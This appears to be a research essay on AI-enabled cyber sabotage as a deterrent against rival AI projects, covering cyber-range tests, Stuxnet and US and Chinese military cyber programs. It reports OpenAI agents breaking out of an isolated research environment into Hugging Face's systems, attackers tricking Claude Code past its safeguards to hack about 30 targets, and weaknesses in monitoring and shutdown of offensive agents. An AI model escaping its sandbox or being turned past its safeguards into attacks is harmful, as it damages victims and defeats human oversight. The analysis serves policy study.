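*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation as saying that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems as a simulation, which has no effect. The episode therefore shows that the agents gained access to a working company's systems, but not how much harm they could have done if told to.

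The Hugging Face intrusion also shows how such attacks get noticed. The company counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and detected the intrusion and shut it down within days. An AI can easily keep trying after that many failures, but a saboteur who wants to corrupt a training run for weeks without anyone suspecting can't leave thousands of failed attempts in the records.

OpenAI did less well. Its security team discovered unusual activity internally, but according to Reuters reporting cited by Forlini, OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face went public on July 16. The agents had begun by breaking out of OpenAI's isolated research environment. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the leading AI companies have lax security, although these attackers started inside.

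### How a guarded laboratory differs

Zero Energy had automated security software, but nobody was watching it, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists this among the caveats in AISI's report. The network was also small, and its software lacked the latest updates. A setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and they only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network. A saboteur would also have to know what to change once inside and how to keep the developers from noticing.

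The test also reset the network between runs, so none of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attacks made the next one harder. A real laboratory that discovers an intrusion will change its passwords, rebuild machines and watch more closely, as Hugging Face did. The 100% success rate in the test is therefore a poor estimate of how often a state could succeed against a laboratory that improves its defences after discovering an attack.

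Other differences favor the attacker. Real organizations have employees who make mistakes and old, half-forgotten systems, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human directing the model could improve the results. A national cyber command could supply all three, but it would need a model with its safeguards switched off, as AISI's were, which is one reason a military might want its own model.

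Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less impressive than the tests. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but attacks had not risen to match (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

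The attacks defenders know about show that AI makes ordinary hacking faster and cheaper against organizations that neglect basic security. They provide little evidence either way about attacks on a well-guarded AI laboratory, and a state that had broken into one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Stuxnet as a measured precedent

Once inside a rival's systems, a saboteur still has to cause significant harm, and the precedent people usually cite is Stuxnet. According to World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*, the worm was released in June 2009 against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel.

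MIRI says that Stuxnet likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Published figures support this if the 11% is read as a share of installed centrifuges. The Christian Science Monitor reported, from international inspectors' records, that Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009 and that Iran had withdrawn about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%, by February 2010. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, gives rounder numbers of nearly 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11%.

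Stuxnet may not have broken all 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran replaced at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from the replacement that the machines had broken, and offered Stuxnet as a possible cause. This model often broke anyway, though not usually in such numbers, so some of the 1,000 would probably have failed without the worm. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further and called the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

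The time Iran lost is harder to estimate. World Politics Review, drawing on a New York Times investigation, concluded that Stuxnet significantly disrupted the program and so delayed it. But the Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who judged that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. That growth shows that Stuxnet didn't stop the program, though it may have delayed it by some months during those five years.

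Barzashka even thinks that the worm may have left Iran better off. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarizes her argument that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise not have found and may have encouraged Iran to tighten security. The number of centrifuges rose after the worm's discovery. Even if Iran did not come out ahead, an attack can show its victim which weaknesses to fix.

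World Politics Review describes Stuxnet as what appears to have been a large and complex covert operation. Its cost would not be comparable to the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra spent on Zero Energy, because the model took over a simulated office network, while Stuxnet's makers had to understand the machines at one particular plant well enough to break them without the operators suspecting. AI may make that kind of work cheaper too, but no test described here measures this. Stuxnet's makers also managed without modern AI, so a capable state does not strictly need advanced AI to attempt sabotage.

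An AI project may be more or less fragile than an enrichment plant. When 11% of the centrifuges break, the others can go on enriching uranium. A large training run ties thousands of chips together, and a fault in a few can interrupt all of them. But developers save copies of the model during training and can return to one after a failure.

### Delay or denial

MIRI's case against the "relative ease" of sabotage rests mainly on those saved copies. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended. They could then resume from the last good copy. MIRI argues that, at best, the attacker would have undone some of their progress.

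The time a rival loses to sabotage depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose hackers begin corrupting a training run on day 30 and the developers discover it on day 45. The developers return to the copy saved on day 30 and lose 15 days of training, plus the time it takes to investigate and clean up. If they had discovered it on day 90, they would have lost 60 days of training. If they can't work out when the tampering began, they may have to start over. Subtle corruption therefore sets the rival back further than a crude attack, but it is harder to do because the change has to escape notice and still damage the model.

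MIRI is equally doubtful about attacks on hardware. A large country's AI chips are of different makes and are spread across many sites and operators, so a single attack is unlikely to reach them all. Somebody would notice the damage and could respond simply by turning off the power, in which case the attack would only slow the project down.

MIRI's author also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but concedes that the sample is limited. These games are weak evidence about how well sabotage works, because the people who design and run them decide what an attack achieves.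 They are better evidence about behavior, and the players turned to covert sabotage without treating it as the start of a war.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Hendrycks and his coauthors are mostly concerned with whether a state can damage a rival's project, and MIRI with whether the project recovers. Damage and recovery could well both be easy, in which case deterrence depends on how long the delay lasts.

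Delaney suggests that sabotage could matter even when it causes no delay. China might plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The American government might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes, which are what a rival fears. Such a claim would be easy to make and hard for the developers to disprove. But a government that thought it was losing a race might use the suspect model anyway. If the tampering were real, the result could be a powerful AI system that nobody properly controls, which is one of the dangers MAIM is supposed to prevent. Corrupted results therefore seem the most dangerous effect a saboteur could aim for.

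### How much delay could repeated sabotage add up to?

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays a rival's AI development by at least six months. He estimates about a 60% chance that China would delay US AI development by that much if it expected superintelligence to disempower it. But the actions he considers range from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and a six-month delay would be hard to achieve with cyberattacks alone if the rival learns from each one.

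As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each successful attack delays the rival by 10 days. The first attack has an 80% chance of success, and the chance halves with each further attempt because the rival closes the gaps the last attack used and watches more closely.

The first attack causes an expected delay of 8 days (80% of 10). The second, at 40%, adds 4 days, and the third adds 2. After three attacks the expected total is 14 days, and after five it is 15.5. However many times the attacker attacks, the total never passes 16 days, less than a tenth of Delaney's threshold.

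If each success delays the project by *D* days, the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each later attempt is *r* times as likely to succeed as the one before, the expected total delay is *D* × *p* / (1 − *r*). With the numbers above, that is 10 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 16 days. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Days lost per success | Change in the chance of success after each attempt | Expected total delay |
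|---|---|---|
| 10 | Falls by half | 16 days |
| 10 | Falls by a quarter | 32 days |
| 10 | Falls by a tenth | 80 days |
| 30 | Falls by half | 48 days |
| 112.5 | Falls by half | 180 days |

An attacker could reach six months with 10-day setbacks only if each attempt cut the chance of success by less than about 4.5%, so the rival would have to learn almost nothing from each attack. Otherwise, each success would have to delay the rival by nearly four months. Raising the first attack's chance of success from 80% to 100% would increase the total delay only from 16 days to 20. Better AI hackers would therefore do little to strengthen the deterrent if they only made the first break-in more reliable. They would help more by finding new ways in as fast as the rival closed the old ones, which AI may well be suited to do.

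The model adds up the delays from each attack, which is reasonable when attacks come one after another. Delays from several attacks in the same week would probably overlap, so a coordinated wave would set the rival back by less than the total. A wave might still be worthwhile, since the rival would have no time to learn between attacks.

The model also leaves out the time lost to precautions, which may exceed the time lost to the damage. After the July break-in, OpenAI said that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity," even though the agents had destroyed nothing. This is a small example of the precautions that Hendrycks and Khoja expect to slow a racing state. A laboratory that has to check every update and vet every engineer may lose more than 16 days in a year.

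A 16-day delay could be enough if two countries are nearly tied, because it might erase the leader's advantage when it matters most. But in that case both countries are close to superintelligence, so the sabotage would keep the race close without restraining it. Restraint requires a delay long enough for governments to negotiate, and two great powers seem unlikely to reach an agreement in 16 days.

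### What better defense does to the threat

How much the chance of success falls after each attempt depends on the defenders, who now have AI as well. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using language models to sort its security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze the record of the attackers' actions, finishing in hours what would usually have taken days.

When Hugging Face first asked leading commercial models to study the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, these were Anthropic's models, and Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals for the test, so they did not face the same obstacle.

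AI companies have since tried to fix this. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. In August, it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that AI favors attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, adds that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across everything they must protect, while attackers can afford to aim it at one part. On the other side, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says that AI lets software makers find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026),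 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him saying that the Linux project, which makes a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

Most of these arguments concern ordinary organizations, but a frontier AI laboratory has a great deal of money and computing power, and it has its newest model before anybody else does. It can use that model to search its own network for flaws before a foreign government has anything as good, and OpenAI says it is doing this. The advantage may not last long. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and a later comparison found a narrower gap, though it left out the most recent jumps. A laboratory that searches promptly therefore has a head start of some months at most, and its staff still have to repair the flaws.

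Physical changes could protect a project further. Delaney suggests that the United States might continue a race by using hardened underground data centers or spreading a model's training across many sites. He also notes the objection, similar to Hendrycks and Khoja's, that hardening would take time and money, which might let China catch up. That objection is strongest when a country starts hardening late, but a government that expected sabotage would start early, and MAIM's advocates want governments to expect it.

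The threat of sabotage can restrain rivals only if they take it seriously, and a rival that takes it seriously will improve its defenses. As cyberattacks become less likely to work, a state that still wants to stop the project has to consider more escalatory options. *Against racing to AGI* warned that if projects are well protected, the threat of missiles could be the only one left. Delaney therefore recommends that people who favor MAIM should not push for AI companies to adopt level 5 cybersecurity, the top level. Weaker security would let rivals see more and make their cyberattacks more effective, which would give them less reason to use missiles.

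Few companies would accept this advice, and a government would have trouble defending it in public. Weaknesses that let in foreign saboteurs also let in thieves, and another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy* is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Perhaps security could be good enough to stop terrorists and criminals without stopping a great power. But hacking is getting cheaper, and criminal gangs may gain capabilities that only great powers have now.

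Even missiles might only delay a determined rival. Suppose a country's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country will add as much in the next year as it had before the attack, bringing it to 110% of its original stock. After two years it will have 310% instead of 400%, which puts it four to five months behind schedule. That is less than Delaney's six months, though the country will also have lost research in the meantime. A government could shorten the delay by giving the surviving computers to its leading project. The delay would be much longer if the attacker also destroyed the factories that make the chips, but the most advanced of these are in Taiwan, so that attack would harm a third party and much of the world economy.

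## Building and staffing the capability

A state needs a permanent organization to keep finding new ways into a rival's systems as the rival closes the old ones. That organization needs capable models, data, operators, legal authority and ongoing access to its targets.

AI models search for flaws and write the code that exploits them. Operators choose targets, use data about each target's network to decide where to look, and check the models' work. Records of past operations can be used to train the models. The law determines who may order an attack on another country's computers. Hackers have to gain lasting access to a rival's networks well in advance, because a government that starts looking for a way in once the rival crosses the red line may be too late.

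American budgets and unit lists partly show how much of this the government is actually building. China's are mostly secret.

### What Cyber Command is buying

U.S. Cyber Command's budget request for its AI for Cyber Operations program rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) quotes the budget documents, which list four areas of work.

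- **Intelligence:** software that processes large datasets, tracks adversaries and supports reconnaissance.
- **Offense:** AI that helps develop targets, plans missions automatically and works out what each mission depends on, so that the command can prepare more attacks in less time.
- **Defense:** faster analysis of malware and of intelligence about intruders.
- **Foundations:** model training, checks on whether the AI is reliable, staff training, and the computing services that generative models and agents run on.

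The 2027 money would also set up AI task forces across the command and give staff access to language models on networks at several classification levels.

The offensive item is the closest to what MAIM requires. Software for analyzing dependencies could help someone planning to disable a data center identify the substation and cooling plant it relies on, but it would be equally useful against an air defense network. The documents justify the program by citing China's investment in AI and its ability to threaten American infrastructure, and say operators need to respond faster than people can alone.

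The program is older than the 27-fold increase suggests. The first $5 million came out of U.S. Cyber Command's operating budget, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. In its fiscal 2023 defense bill, Congress had ordered a five-year plan for AI in cyber operations, DefenseScoop reported, and the command said the plan would start with more than 60 pilot projects.

The sums are also small by the Pentagon's standards. It plans to spend nearly $20.5 billion on cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, up from about $15.1 billion the year before, MeriTalk reports. The AI program would account for about 0.7% of the 2027 total. According to HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, Cyber Command requested $903 million in fiscal 2026 under a heading that covers cyber weapons, tools and infrastructure. That was about 180 times its request for the AI program.

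The command does not expect the program to keep growing. It plans to request $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. Perhaps most of the cost is for setting up infrastructure, or the later figures may be placeholders. Maintaining a sabotage threat for years would presumably require steadier funding, though a state could fund the work through other budget lines.

### The people and units

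Cyber Command appointed its first chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, in November 2025. His job covered both offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He told Axios the command would never release a tool that operated without human control. Asked about harm to civilians, he said existing military rules would apply, and gave the example of training a model "to go hack an entire country."

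Ronzelle Green, who had led research and development at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, took over Cyber Command's top AI role in September 2026. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, found that current and former officials could not say where in the command its AI work was centered. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one official said. This suggests that the command is enthusiastic about AI but has not yet organized itself around it.

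Cyber Command is also short of people. Its head, General Joshua Rudd, told the Senate in a posture statement (2026) that its forces meet readiness standards but are too small for the threats they face. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told the House that the military struggles to recruit skilled operators and to keep them when private companies pay more. In her April 2026 statement, she said AI would take over lower-risk tasks so that operators could concentrate on specialized ones.

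Army Cyber Command has gone furthest in public with this idea. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, nearly a dozen people led by a colonel, to build AI agents that fill particular jobs. By October, the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents train in an isolated test environment before they work on the Army's own network, where people check what they do.

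This work is mostly defensive. Cyber Protection Teams guard the military's own networks, and Project Griffin, a related program, is meant to produce agents that defend the Army's. But Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said the command also uses AI to attack networks, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). He did not describe any offensive agents.

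A commander said that an agent had done in two days what would take an analytics support officer six months. His remark covers only one kind of work, but if it is even roughly right, AI could relieve the shortage of operators. A person currently supervises all of the agents' work. A governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task alone, so the Army expects to loosen that supervision over time.

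### Mythos at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is more closely connected to sabotage because Rudd heads both the NSA, which finds ways into foreign networks, and Cyber Command, which would disrupt them.

The NSA had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, according to Axios. In June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026). It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the model. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according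 to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

In August, current and former officials told reporters that the government was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the same article, a senior official who had recently left said that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament."

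AI can also be used defensively. An American official said that Mythos found flaws in classified government systems during an authorized test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

Several unnamed officials have described tests of Mythos and the NSA's interest in using it for offense, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the agency has used it in a real attack. The phrase "highly protected foreign networks" would fit a secret Chinese AI project, but also a missile command or a foreign ministry.

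### Why the government depends on private laboratories

The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* notes that governments generally do not develop AI themselves. Sutton acknowledged that private companies lead in the technologies that matter for cyber operations. CEPA, a think tank, argues that it would be inefficient for governments to duplicate what companies built for the civilian economy. A company can spread the cost of a frontier model across millions of customers, while a military that built its own would bear the whole cost and pay again when the next generation made that model obsolete.

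In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their AI available on classified systems. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models and has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing them, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Dependence on suppliers gives them leverage. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models to spy on Americans at home or to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1, but a month later a new order allowed them to leave the products in place for the time being.

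The government can also interrupt its own access to AI models. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

These interruptions could weaken a deterrent, because a state that relies on one company's model could lose part of its ability to carry out the threat over a contract dispute unrelated to its rival. Cyber Command's answer is to build systems that can switch between models. Novotny told Axios that this would let operators use even a Chinese open-source model if they wanted one. Switching protects the command against losing a supplier, but the replacement will be worse if the lost model was far better at hacking than the rest.

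The arrangement also gives Anthropic two roles in MAIM. Its models might help the NSA get into a Chinese AI project, and it is itself one of the American projects that China would want to watch and perhaps sabotage. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has put Mythos in a category of "cyber weapons" that companies are releasing. If he is right, a commercial laboratory can become an arms supplier just by improving its general-purpose model.

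### Private operators and proposed safeguards

Companies already supply more than models. A roundtable held by Dartmouth's ISTS, a research institute on security and technology, looked at how they support the government's offensive cyber work, which it defined to include building tools, gaining access and causing effects. Carrying out the operations has long been reserved for the government, as Seymour and Wales (2025) explain in *Partners or Provocateurs?*

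In August 2026, a presidential memorandum loosened that rule. It ordered a program in which approved companies, under government control, may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems. This authority would be hard to use against a rival's AI project, because the program covers only groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against American interests and excludes any group that is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one.

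Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, published the same month, expects companies to use AI agents in the program, since nothing in the memorandum rules them out. The article warns that an agent ordered to attack real targets could do far more harm than those that broke into Hugging Face if its operators lost control of it. It could hit the wrong systems, interfere with other American operations or escalate into a military confrontation. The article proposes eight safeguards:

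1. Test the AI systems beforehand on realistic, secure cyber ranges.
2. Have senior officials certify that each system is fit for use and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and tell Congress about each decision.
3. Monitor the systems in real time.
4. Build in ways for operators to restrain the systems or shut them down.
5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can tamper with.
6. Attack only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
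7. Impose stronger penalties on companies that break their contracts or act recklessly.
8. Report to Congress any operation that exceeds its limits, and make as much of this public as possible.

The article proposes these measures for companies pursuing criminals, and several would be harder to apply to a military operation against a guarded AI laboratory. A test range has to resemble the target, so the attacker would first need good intelligence about the laboratory's network. A shutdown command needs a channel to the agent, but an agent on an isolated network might not have one, and any channel gives defenders something to detect. A state attempting covert sabotage is therefore under pressure to give its agents more independence than would be safe.

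### What is known about China

China publishes no budget comparable to Cyber Command's. In 2024 it dissolved the military's Strategic Support Force and created a separate Cyberspace Force under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, runs its own hacking operations, partly through contractors. Rudd told the Senate that China's cyber force is substantial and draws on domestic defense, cybersecurity and information technology industries.

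The clearest public evidence concerns standing access. Sutton described two hacking groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, as sponsored by the Chinese state. She said China plants the means of disruption in American infrastructure so it can delay military supplies and deployments in a future conflict. The groups have proved hard to remove even after discovery. Sutton and Rudd both had a reason to stress the threat, because they were testifying about the needs of America's cyber forces.

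In the best-known case of AI-run hacking attributed to a state, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 targets (*Cyberwar's New Frontier*, 2026). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers tricked Claude into ignoring its safeguards. Claude then found and tested weaknesses, wrote its own attack code, collected passwords and extracted private data, according to Anthropic's report as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*. The group automated 80% to 90% of the operation, according to a Just Security article.

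Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, so it is a good source on how the campaign worked. Its evidence about who ordered the campaign is harder for outsiders to check.

In August 2026, Taiwan said that it had suffered a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack and that it suspected groups linked to China. Dream, an Israeli AI company, concluded that AI agents had scouted government systems, extracted data and then moved on to the government's technology suppliers.

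Other cases are weaker evidence of state activity. In October 2026, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated and hands-on methods, but automation need not involve AI. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described a group of Chinese undergraduates producing attack code and a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organizations. Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had. If so, a sophisticated attack is no longer good evidence that a government was behind it.

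China regularly denies accusations of hacking. In 2024, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published reports arguing that the United States had invented the story that Volt Typhoon was a group of Chinese state hackers.

### Published links to deterring rival AI projects

No published source links any of the programs or operations described here to deterring rival AI projects. The closest is the claim in Rudd's statement that the advantage in AI goes to the side that uses data and models quickly while "denying similar advantages to adversaries seeking to exploit our systems and data." In context, this is about who has the better tools in a cyber conflict. When Rudd and Sutton refer to deterrence, they mean deterring war and aggression, particularly by China in the Pacific.

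| Program or operation | Offense or defense | Stated or reported purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command's AI for Cyber Operations | Both | Faster operations against China and other adversaries |
| Army Cyber Command's agent teams | Mostly defense | Protecting the Army's networks |
| NSA tests of Mythos | Both | Getting into protected foreign networks |
| August 2026 memorandum | Offense | Disrupting foreign criminal groups |
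| Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon | Offense | Disrupting American forces in a conflict, according to Sutton |
| Campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 | Offense | Spying on companies and governments |

The 2025 campaign is the only one of these cases whose reported victims included large technology companies, which makes it the closest to spying on AI developers. The reports describe data theft but no attempt to slow anyone's research.

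The public record supports the claim that the United States is putting AI into its military cyber forces, but the stated reasons have nothing to do with restraining superintelligence. Secret plans for that could exist, since an agency ordered to prepare an attack on a Chinese data center would not mention it in a budget request.

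## Making the threat believed

A secret plan to attack a Chinese data center does nothing to deter China, because Chinese leaders have to know about the threat and believe it. Governments can show off missiles by parading and test-firing them, but cyber tools are much harder to show off because many stop working once the target understands them.

### Showing a tool or hiding it

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but it fails to deter the attack because the Americans hear of it only after a rogue general has sent the bombers.

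Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military means that, unlike tanks, may not work at all once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did so, and the Americans needed years to recover even some of the ability. Secret access to an AI laboratory's network is even more fragile, since the laboratory may be able to cut it off within hours of discovering it.

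A government could instead announce that it has a way in and refuse to say what it is. Green and Long expect rivals to disbelieve such claims, as the American general in the film does when he calls the machine "an obvious commie trick."

Martin Libicki, a scholar of cyberwar, studied this problem for the Pentagon in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013). He notes that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of the possible reprisals, and finds that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate in this way. *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (Libicki, 2018) explains why. A missile threatens everything within range, but a cyber tool threatens only particular systems, and even its owner can't be sure that it works until hackers have got into those systems. Neither side knows how long the victim would take to recover, which largely determines how much the attack hurts.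 Libicki was writing about punishment, but recovery time matters just as much under MAIM, because it is the delay that sabotage imposes.

Cyber tools also expire. Perkovich and Levite note in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017) that routine maintenance of the target can disable them, so they may be usable only for short or uncertain periods, and their owners have to monitor the targeted networks constantly. A government that proved in January that it could sabotage a rival may have lost that ability by June, and the rival may know this.

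Secrecy also causes problems for the attacker. According to Green and Long, the American government restricts knowledge of such programs so tightly that even participants in classified war games may hear only that a tool exists and will work. One wargamer called these tools "magic pixie dust." Leaders who know this little about a tool cannot easily threaten anyone with it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a completely secret weapon may perform poorly because its users never practice with it under realistic conditions.

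### Ways round the problem, and how they fail

The simplest option is a general boast. In 2015 President Obama told business leaders that if the United States went on the offensive in cyberspace, "a whole bunch of countries would have some significant problems." Such a statement reveals no vulnerability that a target could fix. But the head of security at a Chinese laboratory could believe it and still think the laboratory's own network was safe.

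Published AI tests give rivals more information than a boast does. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an OpenAI model had taken over a hardened test network for $168. This showed every government what American models can do, without exposing a flaw in any real laboratory. But the report doesn't prove that anyone can get into a particular network, and it gives every laboratory a reason to improve its defenses.

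A government could also take credit for past operations, since the victims have probably already fixed the weaknesses that were exploited. The United States has been reluctant to do so. Libicki points out that it never claimed Stuxnet, as it might have if it had wanted the worm to deter others, and that as of 2018 it had never openly retaliated for an injury with a cyberattack. Even so, Stuxnet and the secret documents that Edward Snowden leaked make the American arsenal look impressive to rivals. But Stuxnet is mixed evidence that sabotage works, since Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

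The most direct way to demonstrate a cyber capability is to break into the rival's system. Harris (2013), summarizing Libicki's report, describes leaving a "calling card" there and hoping that somebody passes it on to the national leadership. The aim is to show that the attacker has a capability, that it might use it in a particular situation, and that an attack would do serious damage. A calling card does little to show the last of these, because getting into a system is not the same as making it fail. The engineers who find the card will also close the hole, and they might not tell anyone senior.

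Small acts of sabotage would make the threat more believable. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state can use early escalations to tell a rival that it has crossed a line, and MIRI thinks escalating one step at a time might convince a rival of a state's resolve. China might need a method like this. Delaney observes that it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a threat of sabotage for another bluff.

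The early steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are covert, which makes them hard to use as warnings. An attack can delay a project without warning the victim, who may blame its own engineers. If the victim recognizes the sabotage, it gets the warning but also starts looking for how the attacker got in. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even when nobody knows the culprit, but this works only if the developers suspect sabotage. A state must still decide whether it wants an attack to be noticed, and it risks the rival mistaking a small attack for the start of a large one.

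Relying on small attacks, such as answering every provocation with a minor hack, can weaken the larger threat. Libicki warns that if a state keeps brandishing its cyber tools, a rival may conclude that the state has stopped considering more painful options.

Green and Long suggest showing the effect of a tool while lying about how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth was real while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. An intelligence agency could similarly show the rival government a page from an AI laboratory's internal plans and refuse to say how it got the page. This would prove that the agency could read the laboratory's files, but not that it could ruin a training run. The laboratory would then search for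 the leak, and AI has made such searches faster, as Hugging Face's investigation showed.

A state could also bluff. According to Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a summary of Libicki's report, suggesting that an attack has corrupted a target's data can make the target trust the data less. The attacker need not have done anything, so it doesn't risk losing a tool. But a government that claims to have poisoned a model loses credibility if the model later works well.

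### Whether AI makes revealing cheaper

In *Conceal or Reveal*, a later article on long peacetime rivalries, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

Their earlier essay gives an example of each choice. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans said nothing. In 1983, to expose Soviet lies about shooting down a Korean airliner, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. The method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

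AI that finds new weaknesses quickly makes a hacking tool easier to replace. Suppose a state has one way into a rival's network, with a 50% chance of working when needed. If it reveals the method to prove its ability, it has nothing left. If AI has found five ways in, each with an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one works is 97%, and revealing one lowers it only to 94%. In this invented example, AI lets the state demonstrate its ability and keep most of it.

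But a demonstration also prompts the rival to look for other weaknesses. If its search cuts each of the four remaining methods' chance of working from 50% to 30%, the chance that at least one works falls to 76%. Lonergan (2025) observes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that AI can speed up both the discovery of vulnerabilities and the defense against attacks. So AI makes a tool easier to replace, which favors revealing it, but also easier for the rival to counter, which favors hiding it.

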